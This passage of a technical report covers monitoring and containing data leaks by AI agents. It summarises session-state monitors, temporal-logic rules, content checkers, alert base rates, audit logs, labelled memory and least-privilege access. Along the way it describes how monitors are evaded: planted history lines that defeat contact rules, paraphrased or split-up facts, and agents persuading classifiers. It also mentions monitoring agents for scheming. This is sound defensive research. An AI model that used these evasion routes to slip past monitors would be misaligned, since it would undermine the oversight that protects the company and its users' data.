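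The model's stated reasoning might reveal the purpose. In NordLayer's first case, the coding assistant eventually wrote that secrets had leaked into the session, and a monitor reading its output could have raised an alert. But a model can also give a convincing reason for a bad action, so a sensible rule is to let stated reasoning raise an alert but never cancel one. The auto mode classifier sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. According to samsen-knowledge, Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning so that it can't persuade the classifier to approve a call. Customers of the large providers often can't read the full reasoning because it arrives encrypted.

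### What session state adds

NEXUS gives the clearest measurement of the difference between checking single steps and checking a sequence. The agent submits a plan that lists each step's tool, arguments, required permissions and side effects. Nine fixed rules look for problems such as irreversible actions and network access, and assign each violation a severity. An inspector scans the arguments for credentials, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses. A small statistical model also gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1. NEXUS then uses the first line that applies:

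1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation: block if the risk score is at least 0.75, otherwise ask.
3. A high-severity violation: ask.
4. A medium-severity violation: send back for revision.
5. Anything else: ask if the risk score is at least 0.70, otherwise allow.

On 128 synthetic plans, adding the risk score to NEXUS's rules raised the share of plans that received the right response from 36.7 to 64.1 per cent, by correctly changing 35 responses from "ask" to "block". It did not help NEXUS find more unsafe plans.

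Hossain and colleagues then wrote 120 sessions of several turns each, of which 95 contained an unsafe turn and 25 were legitimate. In 35 of the unsafe sessions, the agent read sensitive data in one turn and sent it out in a later one. The other 60 covered growing permissions, a series of small sensitive reads, and repeated unsafe attempts, with 20 sessions each. When NEXUS checked each turn separately, it caught none of the 95 unsafe turns. With only the addition of session state, a running record of the sensitive items exposed, the permissions used, the unsafe attempts and the total cost, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in the 25 legitimate sessions.

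In one of these sessions, the agent read a sensitive file, summarised it and sent the contents to an outside address. The final call was a plain network request, so it broke no rule. NEXUS flagged the call only after it had kept a record of the file from the first turn.

This shows that a monitor needs session state to catch such leaks, but it does not give a detection rate for real work. Hossain and colleagues wrote both the rules and the sessions, and no single step in the unsafe sessions contained the whole unsafe pattern, so a monitor without session state was almost certain to score zero. They have not tested this version on records of agents doing ordinary work (natural traces), and they list that test as future work. The sample is also small, so even for sessions of the same kind, their 95 per cent confidence intervals include detection rates as low as 96.1 per cent and false-alarm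 rates as high as 13.6 per cent.

The rule that catches exfiltration is also very broad. Hossain and colleagues describe it as firing whenever a session that has exposed a sensitive item makes a call that transmits data. It would therefore flag Ana's email to the supplier even if the email contained only list prices, much as a session label would block it. Session state can also trigger only a question to the user. In a caught turn, a person would have been asked about the call, and the leak would still have gone ahead if that person had approved it out of habit.

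Hossain and colleagues also compared NEXUS with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, acting as a judge. They used 200 plans written without the vocabulary of the NEXUS rules. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of unsafe plans caught, and its maximum is 1.

| Measure | NEXUS | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for detecting unsafe plans | 0.881 | 0.956 |
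| Plans given the right response | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| Time per decision | 0.205 milliseconds | About 1,200 milliseconds |

NEXUS was thousands of times faster but less accurate. It allowed only 19 of the 35 plans it should have allowed, and it sent none back for revision, although it should have sent back 40. GPT-4o also had trouble choosing between asking and revising. A current model would probably judge better than GPT-4o did.

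The speed advantage matters less for data loss than it seems. Forty outward calls at 1.2 seconds each would add 48 seconds to a session, but few people would mind an email leaving a second late. A company could run fast rules on every call and use a language model to judge only the outward calls that follow a privileged read. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar combination.

### Replaying recorded attacks

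For their main results, Kekatos and colleagues took records of agent runs that other researchers had published and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against rules in formal logic. The records included runs from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks mentioned earlier, and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which several harmless-looking calls combine to do harm. No agent ran during the study, so it measures whether a rule would have fired, not how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

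They wrote five general rules of the same form, covering destructive actions, the removal of protections, payments, exports of data, and changes to devices or settings. Each kind of action requires an earlier approval. For an export *a*, the rule is

□ ∀*a* (export(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*)),

where □ means "at every point in the session" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks, or 71.8 per cent, and 1,354 of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o in AgentDojo, or 70.1 per cent. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules with this many false alarms can help people decide which sessions to review but should not block calls automatically.

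The false alarms came mainly from missing information in the records. In AgentDojo, the agent receives one user message and then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. The export rule therefore fired on every export, and a simple list of risky tools would have performed as well. Approvals are common in records where a user takes part throughout. In τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs.

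More specific rules reduced the false alarms. One flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records, and another flagged an email only if the recipient had never been a contact.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
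| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The last column is imprecise because the harmless samples contained only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. But when Kekatos and colleagues pooled runs from many models, the reductions in false alarms were statistically clear.

The email rule helps prevent theft by strangers but does little to prevent accidents. The supplier is one of Ana's regular contacts, so the rule would let the assistant send him the whole ledger. To catch such accidents, the monitor needs the set of permitted readers for the data being sent.

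An outsider can also attack the history that a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line could make the attacker's payment details or address look like a known contact. This defeated the two specific rules in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs they would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then changed the rules to accept a contact only if it came from a lookup that the agent had actually made. This stopped every attack of the kind they tested, without reducing detection or adding false alarms. The original and revised rules gave identical results when there was no attacker, so a test on ordinary sessions would not have revealed the weakness.

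A monitor also has to act in time. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, a general rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of cases, only at that call in 17.7 per cent, and never in the other 29.9 per cent. The early warnings typically came one call ahead. If a monitor sends an alert to a security team while the agent continues, the team will usually be too late to stop the harmful call.

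### Comparing a message with the protected records

Many data loss prevention tools search outgoing text for patterns, such as the format of a card number or a word like "confidential". This works well for access keys and other data with a fixed form, but it fails when the model paraphrases the data, as language models often do.

Suppose the ledger shows that a customer paid 18 per cent below list price. A pattern that matches customer numbers might catch an email into which the assistant had copied that line, but it would miss one that said "one of your other buyers gets almost a fifth off", which contains no customer number. A better classifier wouldn't necessarily help if it checked only the email, because nothing in that sentence shows that the information came from a confidential ledger.

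FlowSeal's content checker also uses the ledger. When the agent tries to write to an outside recipient whom nobody has yet authorised, ordinary code holds the call and gives a separate language model the protected records that the session has accessed and the exact text the agent is trying to send. The model checks whether the text reveals, confirms, denies, summarises or paraphrases any of the records. It returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation might itself reveal protected information. The agent cannot skip this check, and the checker is not given the conversation in which someone may have misled the agent.

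Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal in simulated conversations in which an agent held one person's sensitive data and an outsider tried to obtain it. The outsiders made disclosure look like ordinary work rather than using prompt injections. In one attack, a request for help with a shared document led agents to leak 52.2 per cent of the sensitive items when their only defence was a detailed set of instructions about consent. With FlowSeal, agents leaked 0.5 per cent in that attack and at most 3.3 per cent in any attack. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences.

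The checker accounts for much of this result. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with an automatic refusal, the leak rate in the shared-document attack was 1.3 per cent, but the agents completed no harmless tasks. When they replaced it with automatic permission, the agents completed 79.4 per cent of the tasks and leaked 24.9 per cent of the items.

FlowSeal was less successful when disclosure was proper. In a separate test where the data's owners would consent if asked, agents with FlowSeal delivered 32.7 per cent of the requested items, while agents with the other defences delivered between 61.0 and 85.6 per cent. Shim and colleagues attribute the difference to agents with FlowSeal asking for consent less often. Staff at a company that installed such a monitor might move their legitimate work to another tool. The direct expense and delay were small by comparison, at 1.7 US cents and about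 37 per cent more running time.

The checker is meant to catch paraphrased data, but paraphrase remains its main weakness. Shim and colleagues report that it sometimes misses a reworded value or one buried in a long sentence, and sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a record. They also warn that an agent could split one fact across several messages that each look safe. They prove that FlowSeal prevents unauthorised disclosure unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". In their test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, leaks fell from 34.7 per cent under another defence to zero under FlowSeal, but the test counted only sensitive facts that appeared word for word, so it could not have detected a paraphrase.

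The checker also receives the full text of the protected records, so whoever runs it must be a permitted reader too.

In the algorithm that Costa and colleagues published for FIDES, the label system described earlier, ordinary code checks the policy before every tool call, and a model that has misunderstood a request cannot turn this check off. Shim and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the language model performs all of the policy enforcement, which would make FIDES vulnerable to the same persuasion. They are right that its main target is prompt injection, but it also has a confidentiality policy.

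Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, partly because they could not connect it to their simulation, so they have no experimental evidence for the claim. FlowSeal relies on a language model's judgement at a point where FIDES does not. With its confidentiality policy in force, FIDES would refuse to send Ana's harmless price summary after she had opened the ledger, while FlowSeal could compare the summary with the ledger and allow it. FlowSeal can therefore permit more work, but it may sometimes judge wrongly. The objection would be partly right if a company used the mixed policy described earlier and labelled an outsider's message as a trusted request, but the mistake would then be in the labels.

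### What companies and laboratories report

Most companies that monitor outgoing data still use conventional data loss prevention tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 433 IT and security professionals. Of those whose organisations had lost data, only 16 per cent said such a tool had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* adds that the tools caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left.

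IT Brew describes the 16 per cent as a share of all reported detections, but the Cloud Security Alliance's wording refers to each respondent's worst incident. If a tool blocks 18 of 20 attempted leaks, the company's worst incident will probably be one of the two that got through. The survey therefore can't show that these tools block only 16 per cent of leaks, but it does show that many serious losses got past them. The Alliance carried out the survey with Jazz, which sells a newer kind of data loss prevention tool and so has an interest in the findings.

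Agents are harder to monitor with tools designed around people. Gartner analyst Andrew Bales told IT Brew that users traditionally downloaded a file and then shared it, which gave a tool two events to observe. An agent can instead connect directly to the source. Only 29 per cent of survey respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of how often employees had sent sensitive data to AI tools.

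OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures about monitoring their own agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor had examined tens of millions of internal coding agent sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered an alert of moderate severity, many of them from staff testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level. OpenAI's security and safety teams reviewed the moderate alerts, which would have averaged about seven a day.

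OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so we don't know how many cases both they and the monitor missed. The monitor checks for misaligned behaviour, such as scheming, so it might not flag an agent that mistakenly sends data to the wrong recipient. It also checked actions after they happened, though OpenAI said a faster version could eventually check them beforehand. The figures predate the June incident in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files.

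Anthropic's auto mode does check actions in advance, in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons at length about the calls that the first has flagged. gu-log gives the error rates that Anthropic measured:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed cases among 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |
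| Missed cases among 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also clears some calls that the first stage rightly flagged, so missed exfiltration attempts rise from 18 to 57 in 1,000. That is a reasonable trade-off for a coding agent, which would be unusable if the monitor wrongly stopped one call in twelve. For a session that has read payroll data, a company might prefer to use the stricter first stage alone on calls that send data out.

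The 17 per cent miss rate is particularly important because it comes from real cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted, and many accidental disclosures would be of this kind. However, the sample is small, and nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate between about 9 and 30 per cent. The synthetic attempts may have been easier to recognise than real ones.

### Two leaks in 10,000 sessions

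Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when leaks are rare. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 agent sessions in a month and that 2 of them leak data. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless sessions. The expected numbers of alerts are

true alerts: 2 × 0.99 = 1.98,

false alerts: 9,998 × 0.01 = 99.98.

The security team receives about 102 alerts, of which about 2 are real leaks (1.98 / 101.96, or about 1.9 per cent). If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the team will spend 17 hours finding two leaks. That could be worthwhile for payroll data, but a tired analyst might dismiss the real alerts along with the rest.

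Better detection would hardly change this, because the company would still have about 100 false alerts even if the monitor caught every leak. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000 harmless sessions.

The calculation assumes one decision per session, but many monitors judge every call. At auto mode's rate of 0.4 per cent per call, a harmless session of 40 calls would have a 15 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent:

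1 − (1 − 0.004)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.148.

In 10,000 sessions, nearly 1,500 would contain a false alarm. Auto mode can tolerate this because it usually just refuses the call and lets the agent try something else. But the same rate would overwhelm a team that had to investigate each alert.

The right response to an alert therefore depends on how likely the alert is to be real. With the monitor in the example, asking the user for approval would interrupt only 1 session in 100. But the user would be right to approve about 98 times out of 100, which teaches people to approve without reading. Sending the draft back for revision does little harm when the alert is false and doesn't require anyone's attention. Ending the session should require stronger evidence, such as an access key being sent to an unknown address.

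A company can also reduce false alerts by closely monitoring only the sessions that read privileged data. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions do so, and both leaks are among them, the same monitor would produce about 10 false alerts and 2 true ones. But it would miss cases like the bad advice at Meta. A second check on the alerts also helps if it uses different evidence. A content checker might clear a harmless email that was flagged because of the sequence of calls, whereas a second monitor that looked at the same sequence would probably flag it again.

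The published tests are far too small to show that any monitor reaches the rates a company needs. If the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues performed on these 10,000 sessions as they did on AgentDojo, they would raise about 2,900 false alarms and probably catch one of the two leaks. NEXUS raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions, but the confidence interval for that result extends to about 1,360 false alarms per 10,000 sessions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.02 per cent, a developer would need to run it on about 15,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

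## Logs, memory and response after a session ends

When Ana closes the ledger session, the software discards its context, its label and the monitor's record of earlier calls. Anything the assistant has already written elsewhere remains. Some of that material can leak later, and some may be the only evidence of what happened.

### What closing a session leaves behind

| What remains | Ledger data it may hold | Why closing the session is not enough |
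|---|---|---|
| Logs | Tool results, prompts and drafts | Entries stay until someone deletes them |
| Saved files | Working notes and attachments | Everyone with access to the folder can still open them |
| Long-term memory | A summary or a single price | A later session can load it |
| Cached credentials | None, but they can open the ledger again | A token works until it expires or someone revokes it |
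| Copies at tool providers | Search terms and uploaded files | Each provider deletes them on its own schedule |

Saved copies of an agent's state, known as checkpoints, are easy to overlook. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, treats them as a separate problem because restoring a checkpoint brings back old state. For example, if Ben loses access to the ledger in May and an engineer then restores a checkpoint from April, Ben should not regain access.

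### A note that loses its label

Suppose that during Monday's price comparison the assistant saves a note that the largest customer pays 18 per cent below list price. On Thursday, Ana starts a new session and asks for an email to the supplier about next year's prices. The new session's label starts clean, so anyone may read what the assistant writes. If the software then loads the note as ordinary text, the label doesn't change, and the assistant can mention the discount in the email. A monitor that checks for privileged reads won't detect the leak, because the assistant never opened the ledger on Thursday.

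Ana doesn't have to ask for the note. According to *PersistBench* (2026), system prompts that users have extracted suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load stored memories at the start of each conversation. Data can also leak from one user to another without an attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that saves one scientist's preferred methods to a research group's shared knowledge base, and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group is doing.

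The remedy is to store the label with the note and add it to the label of any session that loads the note. Thursday's permitted readers then become

everyone ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben},

and the software refuses the email to the supplier. *MemLineage* (2026) does something similar for trust labels, with cryptographic protection so that an attacker can't quietly rewrite them.

Deciding which label a note should get is harder. By the end of Monday's session, only Ana was allowed to read its contents. If every note inherits the session's label, the assistant can't even tell Ben that the supplier's office closes at noon. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls this approach sound but unusable, and instead labels each note according to the passages that support it. If the software picks the wrong passages, the label may allow too many readers. For sessions that have read payroll or passwords, the stricter session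 label seems preferable, because losing a few convenient notes does little harm.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that doesn't require the software to judge content. Each memory item carries its audience *A*, the people present when the agent recorded it. The software loads the item into a later conversation only if

*V* ⊆ *A*,

where *V* is everyone who can see that conversation. If the software can't establish who is present, it loads only public items. No forbidden item entered the context in any of 79 synthetic scenarios, though Liu points out that this follows from the rule itself and does not measure resistance to attack.

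The rule would keep Monday's note out of a group chat that includes the supplier, but it would not prevent Thursday's leak. Ana is alone with the assistant, so *V* = {Ana} and the assistant loads the note. The email is a later action, which Liu leaves out of scope. A company therefore needs to check what the agent sends as well as what it loads.

### How SPA carries labels between requests

SPA, the system described earlier in which the agent writes a complete plan before reading anything, provides both checks. It saves each step's result as a value, its label, and a description of what the value represents. When the user makes another request, the model that writes the plan sees only the description. If the plan needs the value, it must include an explicit retrieval step, which also restores the label.

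In Ana's case, the planner on Thursday might see from a description that a summary of customer payments exists. The planner wrote that description before any tool opened the ledger, so it can't contain ledger figures. If the new plan passes the summary to the email tool, SPA compares the summary's label with the most sensitive class the tool may receive, and rejects the plan before any step runs. The limit applies to the tool whoever the recipient is, so an email to Ben would also fail unless the company set up a separate tool for internal mail.

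Girrens and Wang tested how well agents reuse stored results, using multi-request versions of 97 AgentDojo tasks. When a later request needed a result stored by an earlier one, the later plan retrieved it in 89.9 per cent of cases with label checks and 95.4 per cent without them. Hiding stored values from the planner also had little effect on task completion. Without label checks, agents completed 65.9 per cent of tasks when the planner received both values and descriptions, and 3.4 percentage points fewer when it received only descriptions.

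Attacks succeeded in 0.2 per cent of runs with label checks and 0.3 per cent without them. In two of the successes with checks on, SPA had already rejected the plan, so the benchmark probably scored them wrongly. There were too few successes to show how much the labels help. Girrens and Wang concede that the benchmark is a weak test of attacks that wait in memory for a later request. It also measures injection, so it gives no rate for accidents like Thursday's email. SPA's design is a better argument for it, because a stored value can't return without its label.

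### What a log has to answer

After a suspected leak, an investigator needs to know which data the agent read, what it derived from them, and who received the result. A log can record every action and still lack the detail needed to establish this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

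The log should record the tool's arguments, the document and its version, and the fields returned, because an entry such as "Opened the ledger" doesn't show whether the agent read one invoice or the entire customer list. The log should also name both the person who started the session and the agent that made the call. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, which describes the experience of the monitoring software company Datadog, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney warn that when an agent uses an engineer's token, the receiving service may not be able to tell whether the engineer or the agent read the data.

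Showing what the agent derived from the data is harder, because a list of events gives their order but not how they are connected. If the assistant reads the ledger, saves a note and drafts an email, the log should link the note to the ledger and the email to the note. The log must also keep these links across sessions, or an email drafted from the note in a later session will appear to have no source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain.

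The log needs to record the exact content sent, everyone who could read it at the time, and whether the call succeeded. A mailing list's name doesn't identify those readers if its membership has changed since. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a tool history may record that a message was sent, but not which user request authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data.

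A log of a model's inputs and outputs misses actions that never pass through the model. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack in which an add-on for Claude Code read an access token and sent it to an attacker while the software was still preparing the add-on's text. The model then refused to run the add-on, but the token had already been sent, and such a log would have recorded only the refusal.

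The agent must also be unable to change the record. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes storing events in an isolated system where software can add entries but agents can't read or alter them. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by agents. Wang and colleagues found that few published systems report any such protection.

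### The log as a second copy

A log that answers all three questions contains much of the ledger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a complete log a high-value target because it may hold the full task, retrieved personal data and details of access tokens. A company can reduce this risk in several ways, but each makes an investigation harder.

| Measure | What it protects against | What it costs an investigator |
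|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Anyone who reads the log, including an intruder | The log may not show whose price left, or reveal a paraphrase |
| Restricted access | Curious or careless staff | Time spent getting permission, and fewer people who can help |
| Short retention | Theft of old entries | No evidence of a leak discovered late |

Redaction works best for passwords and keys, because an investigator needs to know which one leaked but almost never needs to see it. For ledger data, the software can replace each value with a keyed fingerprint, a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. An investigator with that key and the ledger can then check whether a particular figure appeared in an email. The fingerprint matches only the exact text, though, so the check would miss a figure the assistant had reworded, such as "18 per cent" changed to "almost a fifth".

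Restricting access to a log keeps its full text available, and is the better choice where paraphrase matters. Anyone who opens the log must be permitted to read the data in it, which excludes most security staff from the log of a payroll session. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends tying access to a purpose and extracting only the minimum evidence needed for a dispute. To find out whether the supplier learned a customer's price, an investigator needs the log entries for the ledger read, the note and the email, but not the rest of Ana's entries for that week.

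Short retention is the simplest measure, but it can delete records that an investigation later needs. NordLayer's coding assistant exposed passwords over three weeks, so a seven-day log would have lost most of the sessions. A memory note can also leak months after the agent wrote it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the outline of each session (documents, links, recipients and fingerprints) for a long time and the encrypted full text for a much shorter one. If someone suspects a leak, the company should suspend deletion immediately.

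### Reconstructing a leak with NeuroTaint

Few logs contain all the links an investigator needs. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that tries to reconstruct these links from a recorded session. The company lists which tools count as sources and which count as sinks, where data can do harm. Cai and colleagues designed NeuroTaint mainly to follow text an attacker controls, but a company can add its own sources, such as the tool that opens the ledger.

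For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint first looks for content from a source. It tries four tests in order:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it had attached to the source text when the agent read it.
2. It looks for shared sequences of characters.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts, using numerical representations from a small language model.
4. It repeats that comparison with short pieces of the source, in case one relevant sentence is buried in a long document.

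If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint checks for causal influence. It replaces the source text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call. This could detect the stock order described earlier, which contains no ledger data but depends on whether a customer has paid. The answer is another model's prediction, and that model also rates its own confidence.

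NeuroTaint also saves labels with anything the agent writes to memory and restores them when a later session retrieves that content. In one test scenario, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint connects the report to the original document.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a flow from source to sink. They ran each scenario five times and counted a flow as detected if it was flagged in at least three runs. They used FIDES, Microsoft's label system, for comparison.

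| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms in 200 scenarios without a flow | 16 | 106 |
| Flows across sessions or agents found, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flows by influence alone found, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint missed 6.5 per cent of the flows and raised a false alarm in 8 per cent of the other scenarios. The comparison with FIDES is less informative than it looks, because FIDES is cautious by design and the benchmark counts that caution as a false alarm whenever no content moved. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. A cautious system should have flagged something, so the zeros probably come from how it was connected to those frameworks. The systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which use labels for unsafe actions.

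The result for memory is more convincing, because FIDES cannot carry a label from one session to the next. Even so, NeuroTaint missed 3 of 10 flows in Mem0, its worst result in any framework, and Mem0 is the memory framework in the forecast scenario.

NeuroTaint's false alarms are a bigger concern for office work. The benchmark includes 14 harmless scenarios in which the output only shares a topic with the source, and NeuroTaint flagged all of them. It raised only two false alarms in the other 186. An email based on the public price list covers the same subject as the ledger, so NeuroTaint might well flag it. In the tests, a second review of the flagged cases by Claude Opus 4.6 removed all 16 false alarms but also dismissed eight real flows.

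The benchmark labels also describe what each scenario was meant to produce, which isn't always what the agent did. The agents in the main test used GPT-4.1 mini. When they used Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint found only 54.7 per cent of the labelled flows. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model blocked some attacks before the data reached a sink. That is plausible, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the other flows never happened and how many NeuroTaint missed.

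NeuroTaint analyses the email after the assistant has sent it, so it can't stop a first loss. It can prevent a second by identifying the note that caused the first before another session loads it. A faster version could stop a first loss only if the software held each call until the analysis finished, which would make NeuroTaint a live monitor, with a live monitor's false alarms. NeuroTaint needs the full text of the log, so a company that redacts heavily will get much less from it.

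### What to do when a company suspects a loss

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies that deploy agents to set up monitoring and alerts on their audit data to support incident response. Once an alert or a complaint suggests a loss, a sensible order is:

1. Stop the session, including any other agents it started and any messages it scheduled. Save its context before closing it, since the context may be the fullest record of what the model had read.
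2. Revoke the session's credentials, because a stolen token works without the agent. This is much less disruptive if the agent has its own credentials, since revoking Ana's would also lock her out.
3. Preserve the log. Suspend automatic deletion, ask providers to keep their records, and copy the agent's memory and saved files before anyone changes them.
4. Trace the recipients, starting from each privileged read and following every summary, file and message derived from it.
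5. Clean the memory.
6. Rotate exposed secrets, which means replacing every password or key that the session read and may have disclosed.

In the fourth step, responders can easily assume that data leaked when the logs show only that it could have. Datadog's detection rule flags sessions that contain both a suspicious prompt and sensitive tool output. Levine and colleagues say that a match gives responders a possible path to investigate, but that responders still need another event showing that a reply exposed the data or that a later action sent it to an unauthorised destination. If the supplier did receive a price, Ana's company can ask him to delete the email, but it can't verify that he has deleted it or that he hasn't forwarded it.

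Deleting a record from an agent's memory can leave its contents in a summary. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, let the software build a summary that repeated it, and then deleted the original. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it. The scoring could miss a secret if the reply was in the wrong format, so the true rate may be higher.

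Searching for the secret's exact text would not have been enough either. Three models reconstructed a secret in 62 to 99 per cent of cases when memory held only its parts, in separate records, and a public rule for combining them. *MemLeak* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that store images. After the agent deleted a fact, the remaining texts still revealed it in 18.3 per cent of cases and the remaining images in 12.0 per cent.

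Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery of the deleted record to zero by removing every summary linked to it and rebuilding those summaries from the other sources. This worked because their software had a complete record of which summaries came from which source. Most companies won't have such a record for memory that a model has rewritten several times. They can still isolate everything a suspect session wrote, provided each entry is labeled with its session, as *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes. Isolating the entries before deleting them also preserves evidence. Companies can delete the entries once the investigation is over, and should remove them from checkpoints as well.

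Replacing secrets comes last in this order because the company first needs the log to find out which ones the session read, but it shouldn't wait for a full investigation before replacing a working password. In the experiment with fake credentials, thieves tried some keys within hours. If the log shows that a session read a production password and then made an outward call, the company should replace that password at once while other staff trace the recipients. It also has to fix whatever led the agent to the password, or the next session may read the new one, as could easily have happened in NordLayer's case.

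## Keeping privileged data out of the model's context

NordLayer's coding assistant read a whole file of passwords to get the one access token it needed. If the project had given it only that token, the company would have had far less to lose and fewer secrets to replace. Preventing a read is also more dependable than monitoring what follows, because nobody has to decide whether a sentence in an email came from the ledger. But an agent often needs privileged data to do its job. A company can limit what the agent can read, and it can let the agent use some data without putting it in the main model's context.

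### Access limited to the task

An agent that works for a user often starts with all of that user's rights. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, a guide to a feature of the company's database service, this is the default there, but administrators can set a ceiling on what agents may do. Let *U* be the user's rights and *C* the ceiling. The agent's rights are then

*U* ∩ *C*,

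so a ceiling can remove rights but never add them. The database refuses any operation that the ceiling doesn't list, and nothing the agent does within the session can loosen it. An administrator can still change the ceiling from outside the session.

Suppose Ana is allowed to open both the customer ledger and the payroll. If the ceiling lists only the ledger's database, her assistant can't open the payroll, even if it follows a planted instruction to do so. Snowflake also offers a ready-made read-only ceiling, which lets agents read whatever their users can read. This protects the database from damage but does much less to prevent data loss than limiting which databases the assistant can read, since the assistant could still read the payroll and email it with another tool.

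The ceiling has gaps that an administrator could easily overlook. A ceiling set by a general policy applies only while the database detects that an agent is active. An agent that logs in with a user's ordinary key usually goes undetected and gets the user's full rights. A company can avoid this by attaching the ceiling to the access token it issues to the agent, so that it covers every session opened with that token. A policy for one user also replaces the company-wide policy, so an administrator who gives Ana her own policy and forgets to include the ceiling removes it for her. Some stored programs run with their owner's rights, and a read-only ceiling doesn't restrict what they do.

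*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement built at Amazon. When an agent starts, the software creates a separate token for each thing the agent may do, such as working in one directory or using the network. A tool can't act without the right token, so a planted instruction can change the model's requests but not its permissions. To prevent private source code from being sent out, L3M runs any step that can read it, and every later step of the same plan, without a network connection.

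Credentials should expire soon after the task ends. In the experiment with fake credentials, thieves tried some keys within hours, so a key that lasted an hour would probably have been useless to many of them. Expiry protects the systems that a credential opens, but not data the agent has already read.

### Masked fields and secrets held by a proxy

Masking replaces chosen fields with blanks or codes before the agent receives them. Snowflake lets a masking rule depend on whether an agent is active, so Ana could see customers' names when she opened the ledger herself, while her assistant would see only "Customer 14". The price comparison works just as well with codes. The masked ledger is still privileged, because a supplier who knows the market might recognise a large buyer from the size of its orders. Masking also hides the names for the whole session, so the assistant couldn't address a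 letter to a customer.

A password or access key is easier to hide, because a model can use one without knowing it. The model can leave the secret out of its request and send the request to a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the outside service. The proxy adds the secret and forwards the request. The secret never enters the context, so it doesn't reach the model's provider or a log of the conversation. With such a proxy, NordLayer's assistant could have reviewed the software changes without opening the password file.

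The proxy must send each secret only to the service it belongs to. Otherwise, an attacker who steered the agent could have the proxy send the secret to another address. The proxy should also remove the secret from any reply that repeats it. A proxy protects the secret but not the data it gives access to, because the agent can still use that access.

### Passing data by name

Masking doesn't help when the agent has to work with the sensitive values themselves. For these cases FIDES, Microsoft's label system (Costa et al.), stores the sensitive result in a variable, a named place in memory outside the context. The main model sees only the name, which it can pass to the next tool, and the software fills in the contents when it makes the call. FIDES hides a result only if adding it to the context would make the session's label more restrictive, so the model can still read everything else.

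Ana's ledger session would then go as follows:

1. The assistant opens the price list. It is public and trusted, so the software adds it to the context.
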